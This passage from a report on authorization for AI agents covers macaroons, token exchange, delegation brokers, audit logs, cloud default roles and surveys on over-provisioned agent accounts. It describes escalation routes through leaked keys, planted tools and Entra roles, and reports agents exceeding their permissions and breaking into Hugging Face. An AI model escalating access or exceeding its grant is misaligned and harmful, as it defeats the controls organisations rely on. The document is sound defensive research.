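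Neither kind of exchange has to narrow the authority being passed. In both of the standard's full worked examples, one for each kind, the new token has the same scope as the old one. A request that lists several services can also be broader than it looks, because it covers every listed permission at every listed service. If an agent needs to read the mailbox and write to the contract store, and combines both in one request, it is also asking to write to the mailbox.

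### Narrowing a credential without the issuer

A macaroon is a credential that an agent can narrow itself before passing it on. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a bearer token with a list of caveats, which are conditions that must hold whenever someone uses the token. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

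The payment service keeps a secret key K. To issue a macaroon, it picks a random identifier id and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

The first holder receives id and s₀. To add a caveat c₁, the holder uses the tag as the key for the next tag:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

The holder passes on id, c₁ and s₁, but leaves out s₀. Each later holder does the same, so in general

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

When somebody presents the macaroon, the payment service starts from K, recomputes the tag for each caveat in order, and compares the final tag with the one it received. It also checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

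Any holder can add a caveat using the latest tag, but removing one requires the tag from before it was added. To remove c₂, a holder who has s₂ would need s₁, the key that produced s₂, and HMAC gives no way to recover the key from a tag. Deleting c₂ from the list while keeping s₂ also fails, as does changing "$7,000" to "$9,000" in a caveat, because the payment service will compute a different tag.

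The receiver of a narrowed macaroon can't widen it, but the sender still has the broader version. An attacker who compromises both agents gets both versions. The sender also doesn't have to narrow the macaroon before passing it on, so a compromised agent can pass on all the authority it has, but not more.

### Three hops

Suppose the payment service issues Dana a macaroon for the warehouse budget, and now pays an order only if it receives both the approval agent's signed approval and a macaroon that permits the payment. Dana's macaroon then passes through three hops.

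| Who adds the caveats | Caveats | What the macaroon now permits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service, when issuing it to Dana | Warehouse budget; at most $10,000 | Up to $10,000 from the warehouse budget, to any vendor |
| Dana's ordering app, for the intake agent | At most $7,000; vendor A or B | Up to $7,000 from the warehouse budget, to A or B |
| Intake agent, for the approval agent | At most $9,000; vendor B or C | Up to $7,000 from the warehouse budget, to B |
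| Approval agent, for its payment tool | Order 4502; before 17:00 today | The same, for order 4502 only, before 17:00 |

The intake agent's $9,000 has no effect. The payment service checks every caveat, and a payment of $8,000 would still break the $7,000 limit. Naming vendor C achieves nothing for the same reason. Let A₀ be the set of payments the macaroon permitted when Dana received it, and Cᵢ the set of payments that satisfy the caveats from hop i. The final authority is

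A₃ = A₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃.

An intersection can't be larger than any of the sets being intersected, so authority can't grow from one hop to the next. Dana's laptop order fails on the budget caveat, even if the approval agent's model would approve it.

*Bounded Agents* proves a similar result for a system in which central infrastructure computes the intersection at each hop. The system also gives agents a risk budget that they use up as they act. The proof works only if each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used. Otherwise an agent that had exhausted its budget could start a sub-agent with a fresh one.

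Macaroons can also require proof from another party, through what Birgisson and colleagues call third-party caveats. The payment service could add one to Dana's macaroon, so that the macaroon works only with a fresh proof from the approval agent. The approval agent would then need no spending power of its own, and if deceived, it could at worst approve an order within Dana's limits. This removes the confused deputy from the example more cleanly than checking two sets of permissions, because only Dana's authority is used.

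### Macaroons and Biscuit

Checking a macaroon requires the key K, and anyone who has K can make a new macaroon without caveats, so only the issuing service should check the macaroon. This works for a payment service that issues and checks its own credentials, but not when every agent in a chain spanning several organisations needs to verify the same delegation.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) shows what can happen when several parties share such a key. In its prototype for medical reimbursements, a claim passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. An HMAC tag protected the record of what the claim could cover, and every component that created or checked the record had the key. (The record had the same weakness as a macaroon, although it was not one.) In one experiment, a malicious hospital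 agent raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, computed a new valid tag and signed the request with its own genuine key. The altered record passed the checks on its integrity and on the delegation path.

Biscuit, an open-source token format, avoids the shared key by using public-key signatures. Each holder appends a signed block of restrictions. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token but can't use that key to create one. Holders write the restrictions in Datalog, a small logic language that every Biscuit library can evaluate.

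Public-key signatures take longer to compute than HMACs, but the difference hardly matters for agents. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC on their server and 458 for a signature with RSA, an older scheme than the one Biscuit uses. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built an identity protocol for agents on Biscuit and found that checking a token took less than a millisecond even after five delegations. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a test with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the whole protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time.

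Macaroon caveats can express time limits and limits on a tool's arguments, and Birgisson and colleagues expect most macaroons to contain both. Prakash also says, mistakenly, that caveats are too simple to express either. The practical difference is that each service defines its own macaroon caveats, so two companies have to agree on what a caveat means before either can rely on the other's.

### The holder or a central server

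Both formats let the holder narrow a credential alone. With token exchange, a central server issues a new credential at every hop.

| | The holder narrows | A central server reissues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at each hop | A local computation | A network request |
| If the server is down | Delegation continues | Delegation stops |
| Who decides how much to narrow | The holder | The server, which can also refuse |
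| When the issuer learns of a delegation | When somebody uses the credential | Before the receiver gets the credential |
| Who can create broad credentials | The issuing service | The central server, for every service that trusts it |

The choice matters most for revocation. Suppose Dana leaves the company at noon and an administrator revokes her login token. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking hers may leave the agents' tokens working. If each token lasts an hour and the server never checks the original again, a chain of three agents that each exchange tokens just before expiry could keep using Dana's authority until almost three o'clock. A company that uses token exchange has to link the tokens itself, for example by having the server record which token came from which.

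A macaroon can't outlive its earliest expiry caveat, because later holders can't remove that caveat. To end it sooner, the payment service can delete the key behind it, but this disables every version derived from that macaroon, including those held by agents doing legitimate work. To cut off a single agent, somebody must already have added a caveat that requires a recent proof from a revocation service each time the macaroon is used, which removes much of the speed advantage.

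Revoking a delegation is more complicated when an agent works for several people. If the approval agent handles orders for Dana and a colleague, revoking Dana's delegation should not stop the colleague's orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called VERA that revokes individual links in the network of delegations and leaves an agent reachable as long as one independent path to it remains valid. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes another scheme, AITH, which pushes revocations out within one second. That is fast enough for most purposes, but an automated payment can finish sooner.

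For a company running its own purchasing agents, central reissue is probably the better choice. The company already operates the server, a network request takes little time compared with a model call, and the server can enforce narrower permissions when a compromised agent would not. Letting the holder narrow its own credential makes more sense between organisations with no common server, or for an agent that starts many short-lived sub-agents.

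### Delegation Without Trust

*Delegation Without Trust*, published by two researchers at VotalAI on 31 August 2026, is the most detailed attempt to combine these techniques for agents. VotalAI sells LLM Shield, a product built on the same principles. The paper derives eight requirements for a system whose model an attacker may control. It compares them with the default behaviour of the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and with the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

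| Requirement | Three frameworks | MCP specification |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a human's grant | No | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A credential works only for the program that received it | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches the components that enforce it | No | Partly |
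| A tamper-evident log ties every privileged action to its delegation chain | No | No |
| Infrastructure makes the decision, never the model | No | Partly |

The evidence differs between columns. The researchers ran a real LangGraph workflow, with a script in place of the model, and calls outside the agent's task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 version of the specification. MCP does better because it builds on OAuth. Each token works at only one named server, so a thief can't use a stolen token at another.

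A "no" means that developers have to supply the control themselves, since none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. A separate audit of per-call checks reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The MCP column is less certain. A second table in the same paper, which compares nine standards, rates MCP as lacking key rotation and revocation and as partly covering the log. The researchers describe that table as their own reading of the specifications and invite others to check it. They also find that no single standard meets all eight requirements, which would still be true if a few ratings were corrected.

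To meet them, the researchers wrote a broker of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and tools. A delegation through it works roughly as follows:

1. The human's login produces a first token, which the broker issues to the main agent.
2. When that agent delegates a task, it asks the broker for a new token. The broker checks that the request comes from the program the old token belongs to.
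3. The broker issues a short-lived token with narrower permissions, tied to the sub-agent's workload identity.
4. The sub-agent sends every tool call through the broker, which checks the token, its caveats and whether anyone has revoked it or a token it came from.
5. The broker adds the delegation chain to a log.

In this design, a central broker reissues tokens with macaroon-style caveats. In tests, it blocked all four attacks that the researchers' default runtime had failed to stop: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent seeking wider permissions and a compromised sub-agent. It also withstood eleven attacks on its own design, such as removing a caveat or using the child of a revoked token, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. On a laptop, each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4.

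The 200,000 rejected tokens say little about the broker's strength. If its tags are 128 bits long, the chance that even one of 200,000 random guesses is correct is about

200,000 / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁴.

The test can reveal programming mistakes, such as accepting an empty tag, but any correct use of HMAC would pass it.

The experiment measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could perform across 2,000 randomly generated delegations. The synthetic environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when an ordinary bearer token was passed along unchanged, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

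This largely follows from the design. The bearer token covered the whole environment and the broker's token covered only the sub-agent's task, so 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers generated. They acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices and emphasise that the broker's figure stays the same as the environment grows. That is an advantage, but it assumes that somebody can state in advance exactly which actions a task needs. The researchers had this information because their random generator specified the actions for every task, but a developer who delegates "sort out the problem with this vendor" doesn't have it.

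The broker only stops a confused deputy from acting outside its grant. If the approval agent held a token for order 4502, the broker would not stop a false invoice for that order.

One attack succeeded in a boundary test: the broker accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the victim's workload identity. The researchers report this as a design assumption rather than a flaw, which is fair, since every key-bound token depends on the same assumption. It still matters in practice for agents that share an identity, because a token issued to one would work for the other.

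The tests did not use a live model, and the researchers have not yet integrated the broker into any of the frameworks they examined. They also have not released its code, so nobody else can repeat the measurements on the same program.

### Records of a delegation chain

An investigator tracing a bad payment wants to know who delegated what to whom. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a chain of delegation tokens as sound if the first token comes from a human, the receiver of each token is the sender of the next, and each later token contains a hash of the one before it. If someone alters an early token, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the next one.

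Ordinary token exchange can list the parties in nested actor entries, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating the list over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that different types of token don't represent the actor in a consistent way. Both are drafts for internet standards. *AI Identity* reports that, as a result, no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace the authorization back to the original human.

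Prasad and colleagues propose two levels of evidence. In a declared chain, the authorization server vouches for the sequence of agents, and everyone has to trust the server. In a verified chain, each agent also signs its own step, so the server can't falsely record an agent's participation without that agent's key. Either kind can show a service the full chain, part of it or only the latest agent, so a company doesn't have to reveal all its suppliers' agents. But a service can't refuse requests that passed through a particular agent if the chain it receives leaves that agent out.

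An agent's own signature is weak evidence once somebody has stolen its key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) analyses this case for agents run by different organisations, and has both organisations authorise the link between their agents.

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) moves the record from the token to a shared log. For each action, an agent signs an entry with its identifier, the time, the type of action and a hash of the context, such as the version of the policy in force. The log stores the entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. The log regularly signs the root, which would change if an old entry were changed. Proving that an entry is in the log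 requires only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, about twenty for a million entries.

Before acting on a request, an agent asks a proof server for evidence of the earlier steps. It checks each signature against the public key in the signer's Agent Card and follows the links back through the entries. If a step is missing or a signature doesn't match, the agent stops. Malkapuram and colleagues illustrate this with the security certification of a US government cloud service, where the chain has eleven entries, five from agents and six from humans who approve the stages.

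The paper describes a design and reports no measurements. Its worked example also differs from the design because it builds a chain instead of a tree. Each new root is a hash of the previous root and the new entry, so checking an early entry means recomputing every later step. This is easy to fix. A more basic limit is that the log records authority without restricting it, so a fraudulent payment can have an accurate entry.

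### Testing delegation

A complete and correct record can also hide a widening of authority. Donno and colleagues ran fifteen attacks on their reimbursement prototype, and it rejected fourteen, including forged senders, altered amounts and repeated requests. The last attack added permission to approve reimbursements to what the patient's agent had delegated to the hospital's agent. The component that checked the delegation path accepted this, because it compared only the order of the agents and the final destination with what it expected. In their notation, a valid path does not imply that

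Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ.

They tested this component on its own, so an outsider without the shared key could not have used the gap to attack the whole system. The fix is to compare permissions as well as names at each hop. Macaroons include this comparison because the service evaluates all the caveats together.

The prototype's full set of checks took about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time. Donno and colleagues work at a Norwegian university and report two ways to defeat their own prototype, which makes their results more credible than most in this area. But they were still attacking a system they had built, with a fixed chain of four known agents. Prakash, who built AIP, ran 600 attacks on it, all of which failed, and VotalAI attacked its own broker. Designers tend to test the attacks they designed their scheme to stop, so a perfect score is weak evidence about attacks they did not think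 of.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls evaluations of authorization underdeveloped and proposes a common test suite. Each workflow in the suite would specify which calls the system should allow and which it should refuse. In one workflow, a sub-agent receives limited authority to produce a report and must lose that authority after delivering it. The suite would also measure how much legitimate work gets done, because a system could get a perfect security score by refusing every request.

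## Why agent accounts hold more access than they need

Attenuation limits what an agent can do with authority that someone delegates to it. But the agent also has its own account, often with more permissions than its tasks need. Most of the excess comes from decisions that look reasonable at the time.

When an agent is used to check purchase orders and approve the valid ones, an administrator has to set up its account before the first order arrives. Neither the agent's task nor its code specifies which systems it will need to consult, since one order may depend on a contract and another on a delivery record or an old email. The administrator therefore has to guess, and a sensible guess includes access to anything the agent might plausibly need.

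Administrators who have to guess which permissions an agent will need tend to grant too many, because extra permissions usually cause no visible trouble, perhaps for years. A missing one holds up an order, and someone complains the same day. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent will need a certain permission, and that not having it would then cost $200 in delays. Suppose also that granting it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million fraud. Withholding the permission costs $20 on average and granting it costs $100, so the company should withhold it. But the administrator grants it, because they hear about every delay and will probably never see the fraud.

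Companies treat their employees in much the same way. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), they deliberately grant broad access to avoid holding up work. (Oso sells authorization software.)

Agents often run under existing accounts instead of being granted their own permissions. A developer testing an agent will run it under their own login or under an account that another program already uses. The developer's login gives access to everything their job requires, which may include deploying code and reading customer data. A shared account must have the access that every program using it needs, so each program also gets the access meant for the others.

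Borrowing existing credentials saves the work of building authentication for an agent. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey report for the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, asked how long it takes to build and maintain authentication for a typical agent. Of the respondents, 23% estimated one to three days, 20% estimated four to ten days, 7% estimated longer, and a third did not know.

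Cloud vendors also guess what access an agent will need. They want a new customer's first agent to run within minutes, so the default role has to cover almost anything the customer might build.

After a successful pilot, the agent moves into daily use with the account it already has. If the pilot fails, people stop using the agent, but its credentials keep working until somebody removes them. That person first has to know that the agent exists, and only 21% of organisations keep a real-time inventory of their active agents, according to Strata Identity (2026), which sells identity software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that many organisations don't replace machine credentials regularly because they fear breaking something. Replacing them would shut out anyone with a stolen copy, but it wouldn't reduce the excess access, because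 the new credentials would open the same account.

### Effective reach

An account may be able to do more than its own list of permissions shows. Some permissions let it act as another identity, so its effective reach includes that identity's permissions as well as its own.

Let P(x) be the permissions granted directly to identity x. Let I(S) be the identities that somebody with the permissions in S can act as, either by assuming them or by reading a secret that belongs to them. For an agent a, start with

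R₀ = P(a)

and in each round add the permissions of every identity now within reach:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ ⋃ P(x), for all x in I(Rₙ).

The procedure stops when a round adds no new identities, which always happens eventually because a company has a finite number of them. The final set is the closure of the agent's permissions, which is the agent's effective reach.

Suppose the approval agent's account can read draft orders, approve orders up to $10,000, and read the purchasing team's configuration store, which contains the team's vendor rules. During the pilot, a developer left a deployment key in the same store.

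| Round | Identity newly within reach | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The approval agent itself | Read draft orders; approve up to $10,000; read the configuration store |
| 1 | The deployment account, through the key in the store | Start programs in the purchasing cluster, under any service account there |
| 2 | The payment service, by starting a program under its account | Tell the bank to pay any amount to anyone |
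| 3 | None | Nothing |

None of the three original permissions is explicitly for payments, so a reviewer would probably approve the list. The $10,000 ceiling no longer holds either, because the payment service enforces it in its own code, and an attacker's program running under the same account can skip that code and call the bank directly. Deleting the forgotten key would reduce access to the original three permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face expanded their access in a similar way, moving from a worker's account to a secret store to a connector with administrator access.

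The calculation can overstate the danger, because an attacker who only steers the model can make only the calls that the runtime offers. If no tool opens the configuration store, the attacker can't get the key without also compromising a tool or running their own code. The calculation can also understate the danger, because it leaves out software flaws and any secret that nobody knows is in a file. It also excludes other agents that would carry out a harmful request if asked, because the attacker never obtains their identities.

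### Defaults in Vertex AI and AgentCore

Google's Vertex AI platform runs customers' agents in a service called Agent Engine. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a March 2026 test of the service's default permissions. (Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for finding excessive permissions.) The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the machine's metadata service. This gave them the credentials of a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages for the customer. By default, this account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, so even an agent that only answered questions about opening hours would have had access to all those files.

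The researchers also used the same credentials to download the private Google container images that run the Vertex AI service, though Google told them that the account could not alter the production images.

Unit 42 also found that the account's tokens had scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which customers could not edit. These scopes did not by themselves give the account access to anyone's mail or files. A scope only sets an outer limit on what a token can do, and the account also needed permission to open the data, which it did not have by default. Unit 42 acknowledges this but objects to the scopes as a latent risk, which seems fair because one mistaken grant of permission would let the account use them.

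Unit 42 planted the malicious tool itself, so the test measured what a compromised agent could reach, not how easily an outsider could compromise one. In response, Google documented how Vertex AI uses these accounts and changed the deployment process in its agent development kit. It also recommends that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the default account's permissions, so customers who use that account may still have the problem. In January, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), written for the security vendor XM Cyber, had reported a related weakness. Default settings in Vertex AI let users with few privileges take over service agents with more.

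AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore deploys an agent with one command and can create a role for it. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, from April 2026, found that this role gave the agent access to other agents' resources throughout the customer's AWS account. The agent could read or alter any other agent's memory, download any container image, call any other agent, and run code in any code interpreter.

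The role also gave agents indirect access to more permissions. Each code interpreter runs under its own role, so an agent that sends code to an interpreter can use the interpreter's permissions as well as its own. An attacker needed a memory's identifier to open another agent's memory, but the researchers found the identifier inside the target agent's container image, which the default role allowed them to download. A reviewer who considered each permission separately could easily have missed that access to the image helped an attacker open the memory.

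AWS did not dispute the description. It told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to the documentation that they are meant for development and testing. That position is reasonable for a tutorial, but it relies on developers to replace a working role just before launch with one that might not work, and they have strong reason to put that off. A default that covered only the new agent's own resources would have been safer for developers who never read the warning.

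### Escalation paths in Entra Agent ID

Microsoft has tried to end agents' reliance on employees' logins with Entra Agent ID. It adds identities made for agents to Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users and programs. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) describes the platform as generally available by November.

In Entra, an agent identity has permissions but no credential. The credential belongs to a blueprint, the template from which the organisation creates its agents. According to *Entra Agent ID* (2026) by Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells security monitoring, one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, and anyone with its credential can obtain tokens for all of them. If other organisations use the blueprint, the credential also works for the agents in their tenants. This design stops an intruder from attaching a new credential to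 a single agent, a known way to hijack conventional programs in Entra, but it gives the blueprint's credential the combined access of every agent made from it.

Microsoft also limits the access administrators can give agents. According to its authorization documentation, it blocks the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, which controls the whole tenant, and some permissions on Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach an organisation's users, mail and files.

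Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes a test of these limits. Compass, a security-testing firm that publishes a free tool for finding such problems, tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity. Entra refused 97 and accepted 944. Many of those 944 do little harm, so the count alone is a poor measure of risk, but Compass classed six of the accepted Graph permissions as dangerous.

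One of the six lets an agent assign roles in the directory. In a demonstration, an attacker who controlled a blueprint owner's account added a credential to the blueprint, acted as one of its agents, and used that agent's permission to make the owner a Global Administrator. Microsoft does not let agents hold that role, but this agent could still assign it. Another of the six lets an agent add credentials to existing applications, although Microsoft blocks a similar permission because it allows an agent to manage all applications. An attacker can exploit either permission only if an administrator has already granted it to the agent. An administrator who knows that Entra blocks dangerous permissions might reasonably assume that the ones it allows are safe.

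Microsoft's documentation describes the roles open to agents as lower-privileged ones, "such as a reader role", but its list includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and AI Administrator. In Compass's tests, the AI Administrator role could add credentials to blueprints, so an agent with this role could apparently take over other agents in its tenant. Compass also found no limits on the roles an agent can have in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where an agent could even be an Owner.

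Entra's ban on custom roles for agents may itself lead to over-provisioning. It stops administrators from creating dangerous roles, but also from creating narrow ones. An agent that needs one capability of a built-in role gets the entire role, unless a Graph permission covers the same work. Microsoft's list of known issues from the preview period describes a similar limit for people who manage agents. They had to use the broad built-in roles because custom roles could not include the necessary actions.

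Reviewers can also miss permissions that an agent inherits from its blueprint, because these don't appear on the agent's own record. Compass Security found that a reviewer has to combine the blueprint's settings with the permissions granted to the blueprint's local copy in the tenant.

A separate flaw affected Agent ID Administrator, a role for managing agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that anyone with this role could become the owner of any service principal, Entra's name for a program's account in a tenant. They could then add a credential and act as that program. Silverfort demonstrated this on a program that had the Global Administrator role. Agent identities are a kind of service principal, and Silverfort suspects that the permission check did not distinguish them from other kinds.

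Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March, finished the fix on 9 April, and paid a bounty. The title of SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* is misleading, because the flaw benefited whoever administered the agents, and Microsoft does not allow agents to hold the Agent ID Administrator role. Silverfort, which sells identity security, found that about 99% of its customers' tenants had at least one privileged service principal, so an attacker using the flaw would have had a worthwhile target in almost all of them. However, few organisations had yet assigned the Agent ID Administrator role.

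The gaps Compass found have no comparable fix on record. Bertram's guide of 5 November still lists the incomplete block on permissions and the lack of limits in Azure among the ways to take over a tenant. Microsoft notes in its documentation that the lists of allowed roles and permissions will change. Compass worked on the product for only about two weeks and warns that some of the behaviour it saw may also change.

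### How common over-provisioning is

The best-known figures come from Baron's survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 52% of respondents chose an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% an identity of the agent's own and 31% a human user's identity. The answers add up to well over 100% because organisations use several methods at once, so the 43% is the share of organisations that put at least some agents on shared accounts. The share of agents on such accounts could be much lower or higher.

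Baron also reports that 52% of respondents said agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for a person or another system. Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, though only 21% agreed strongly. The 74% figure measures agreement with a statement that suits the sponsor, and nobody counted permissions. It is still useful as evidence of what the people who run these systems think.

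A later survey appears to contradict it. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents were not over-provisioned. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey with Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. People may think that agents in general have too much access but that their own do not. Only 33% of the same leaders said they provision agents with least privilege, while the rest rely on broad standing permissions that they review periodically, rarely or never. Some of those permissions may fit the work, but two-thirds of these organisations have no strong basis for their confidence.

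The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations had seen growth in non-human identities. SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed more than 500 professionals, 85% of them in the United States. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) puts the share of organisations at 75% and states that sponsors paid for the work but did not help design the survey or analyse the results. The question covered every service account and API key, so the growth is not all due to agents. SANS asked whether the number of identities had grown, not by how much, so Infosecurity Magazine's headline about a "76% increase" confuses the share of organisations reporting growth with the amount of growth. More accounts mean more permissions to review, but the survey figure doesn't show that any account has more permissions than it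 needs.

InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise in Security* (2026) describes a survey by Teleport, which sells infrastructure access software, based on interviews with 205 security and platform leaders. In the survey, companies with over-privileged AI systems had 4.5 times as many security incidents as the others. Excess permissions may well have caused some of these incidents, but companies that are careless with permissions are probably careless in other ways. Companies that use AI more also have more opportunities for incidents, and an interviewee who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to have noticed excess permissions.

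### Unused, unneeded and dangerous permissions

Security vendors often headline figures above 90%, but two of these, both 92%, don't measure excess permissions. SANS reports that 92% of organisations fail to rotate, or regularly replace, most of their machine credentials every 90 days. Even that claim seems overstated. In the survey's own figures, 8% rotate more than three-quarters of them, 59% rotate fewer than half, and 15% don't know. If those categories are complete, the remaining 18% rotate at least half but no more than three-quarters.

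The other 92% comes from Entro Security, which sells a platform for managing non-human identities. It is the share of organisations that expose such identities to third parties, according to the company's press release, published by CyberNewsWire (2024). Entro also claims in the release that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges, but the underlying report, *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity*, gives 90% of tokens. The report doesn't define "excessive", and it draws partly on data from Entro's own customers. Both figures also predate most of today's agents.

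"Excessive" could refer to at least three different quantities.

| Permission is | Meaning | Example for the approval agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | The account did not exercise it during the period measured | Reopening last year's orders, which the agent does only in January |
| Unneeded | The account could do all its tasks without it | Reading every contract, when the agent needs only those of vendors with open orders |
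| Dangerous | An attacker could do serious harm with it | Approving orders, which the agent does every day |

Recent use is an unreliable measure of how much access an agent needs. An approval agent may need a permission that it uses only in January, even though a 90-day study in summer would count that permission as unused. The same agent may read contracts every day through a permission far broader than the work requires. Logs can show which permissions an account has used, but someone who understands its tasks has to judge which ones it needs.

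Oso and the data-security company Cyera studied 2.4 million workers. Oso reports that over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions and touched 9% of the sensitive data. It also reports that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. The 96% in the study's headline is the share of permissions that went unused. The study covers employees, so its findings apply to agents only where agents take over employees' access.

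Even the 4% depends on Oso's method, which counts an action on a type of resource as one permission. An employee who may read 500 sales records and opens one of them has used 100% of that permission, but only 0.2% of the records. Counting records instead would show a much larger excess for the same employee.

An agent's most dangerous permissions may be ones it needs. Datadog Security Labs describes an agent that helps employees get back into their accounts when they have to set up multi-factor authentication again. An attacker who gained its permissions could use them to get into any user's account in the tenant. A review that removed every unused or unneeded permission would leave these in place.

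The figures are also shares of different things. If a company has 100 agents with 100 permissions each, and every agent has exactly one permission it doesn't need, then 1% of the permissions are unneeded but 100% of the agents are over-provisioned. Oso's 96% is a share of permissions, Entro's 97% is a share of identities, and the 33% from Enterprise Management Associates is a share of organisations.

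Some surveys of agents' behaviour provide indirect evidence of excess access. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which Zenity commissioned, 53% of organisations reported that an agent had exceeded its intended permissions. This can happen only if the agent's account allows more than its owners intended or if nothing enforces the limit. The survey would not detect an agent that has had administrator permissions since the pilot but has never used them.

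## Finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions

To remove an agent's excess permissions, an administrator has to know which ones to keep. This can be written as an optimisation problem. Let G be the set of permissions the agent holds, and let w(p) be a positive risk weight, a number for the harm an attacker could do with permission p. Nobody knows what the agent's next task T will be, so treat it as random. The administrator wants to

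minimise Σ w(p), summed over all p in G,

subject to Pr(G is enough to complete T) ≥ q,

where q is the share of tasks the company insists on completing, say 99%.

The weights should reflect effective reach, including what each permission allows indirectly. Adding up even good weights misses some dangers, because two permissions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read confidential contracts and email outsiders can leak the contracts. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan therefore proposes banning certain combinations, whatever the task.

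If the company knows all the tasks, and each task tᵢ needs one fixed set of permissions N(tᵢ), the problem is easy. To complete every task, the agent must have every one of those sets, so the answer is their union:

G = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ).

Removing any permission from the smallest sufficient set breaks a task, and adding one increases the risk. The set is the same however the risks are weighted, so nobody has to agree on the weights.

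### Several permissions for the same job

Taking the union of the permissions chosen for each job may not minimize risk when more than one permission allows the same job. Suppose the approval agent must read an order and its contract. One permission allows reading orders and two other actions, another allows reading contracts and two other actions, and a broader one allows reading both, plus two further actions. If risk is the number of actions allowed, choosing the lowest-risk permission for each job separately gives a total of 3 + 3 = 6, but the broader permission covers both jobs with a risk of 4.

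Choosing the combination of permissions with the lowest total weight is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Real cases are usually small enough to solve exactly. Agreeing on how much weight to give each permission can be harder, as Xu (2026) found in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* by analysing the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish.

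In Xu's example, either of two permissions is enough to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, and neither includes everything the other allows. The first covers 286 methods in 10 services, and 144 of those methods change something. The second, which Google labels read-only, covers 565 methods in 27 services, and Xu counts 61 of those methods as changing something. A company might prefer the first to limit leaks, because it covers fewer methods and services, or the second to limit damage, because fewer of its methods change anything.

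This happened in 30% to 33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these figures don't show how often a working agent would face such a choice. Xu also ranked the competing sets by four measures of risk, including the number of methods and services. On Google, two of the measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the pairs.

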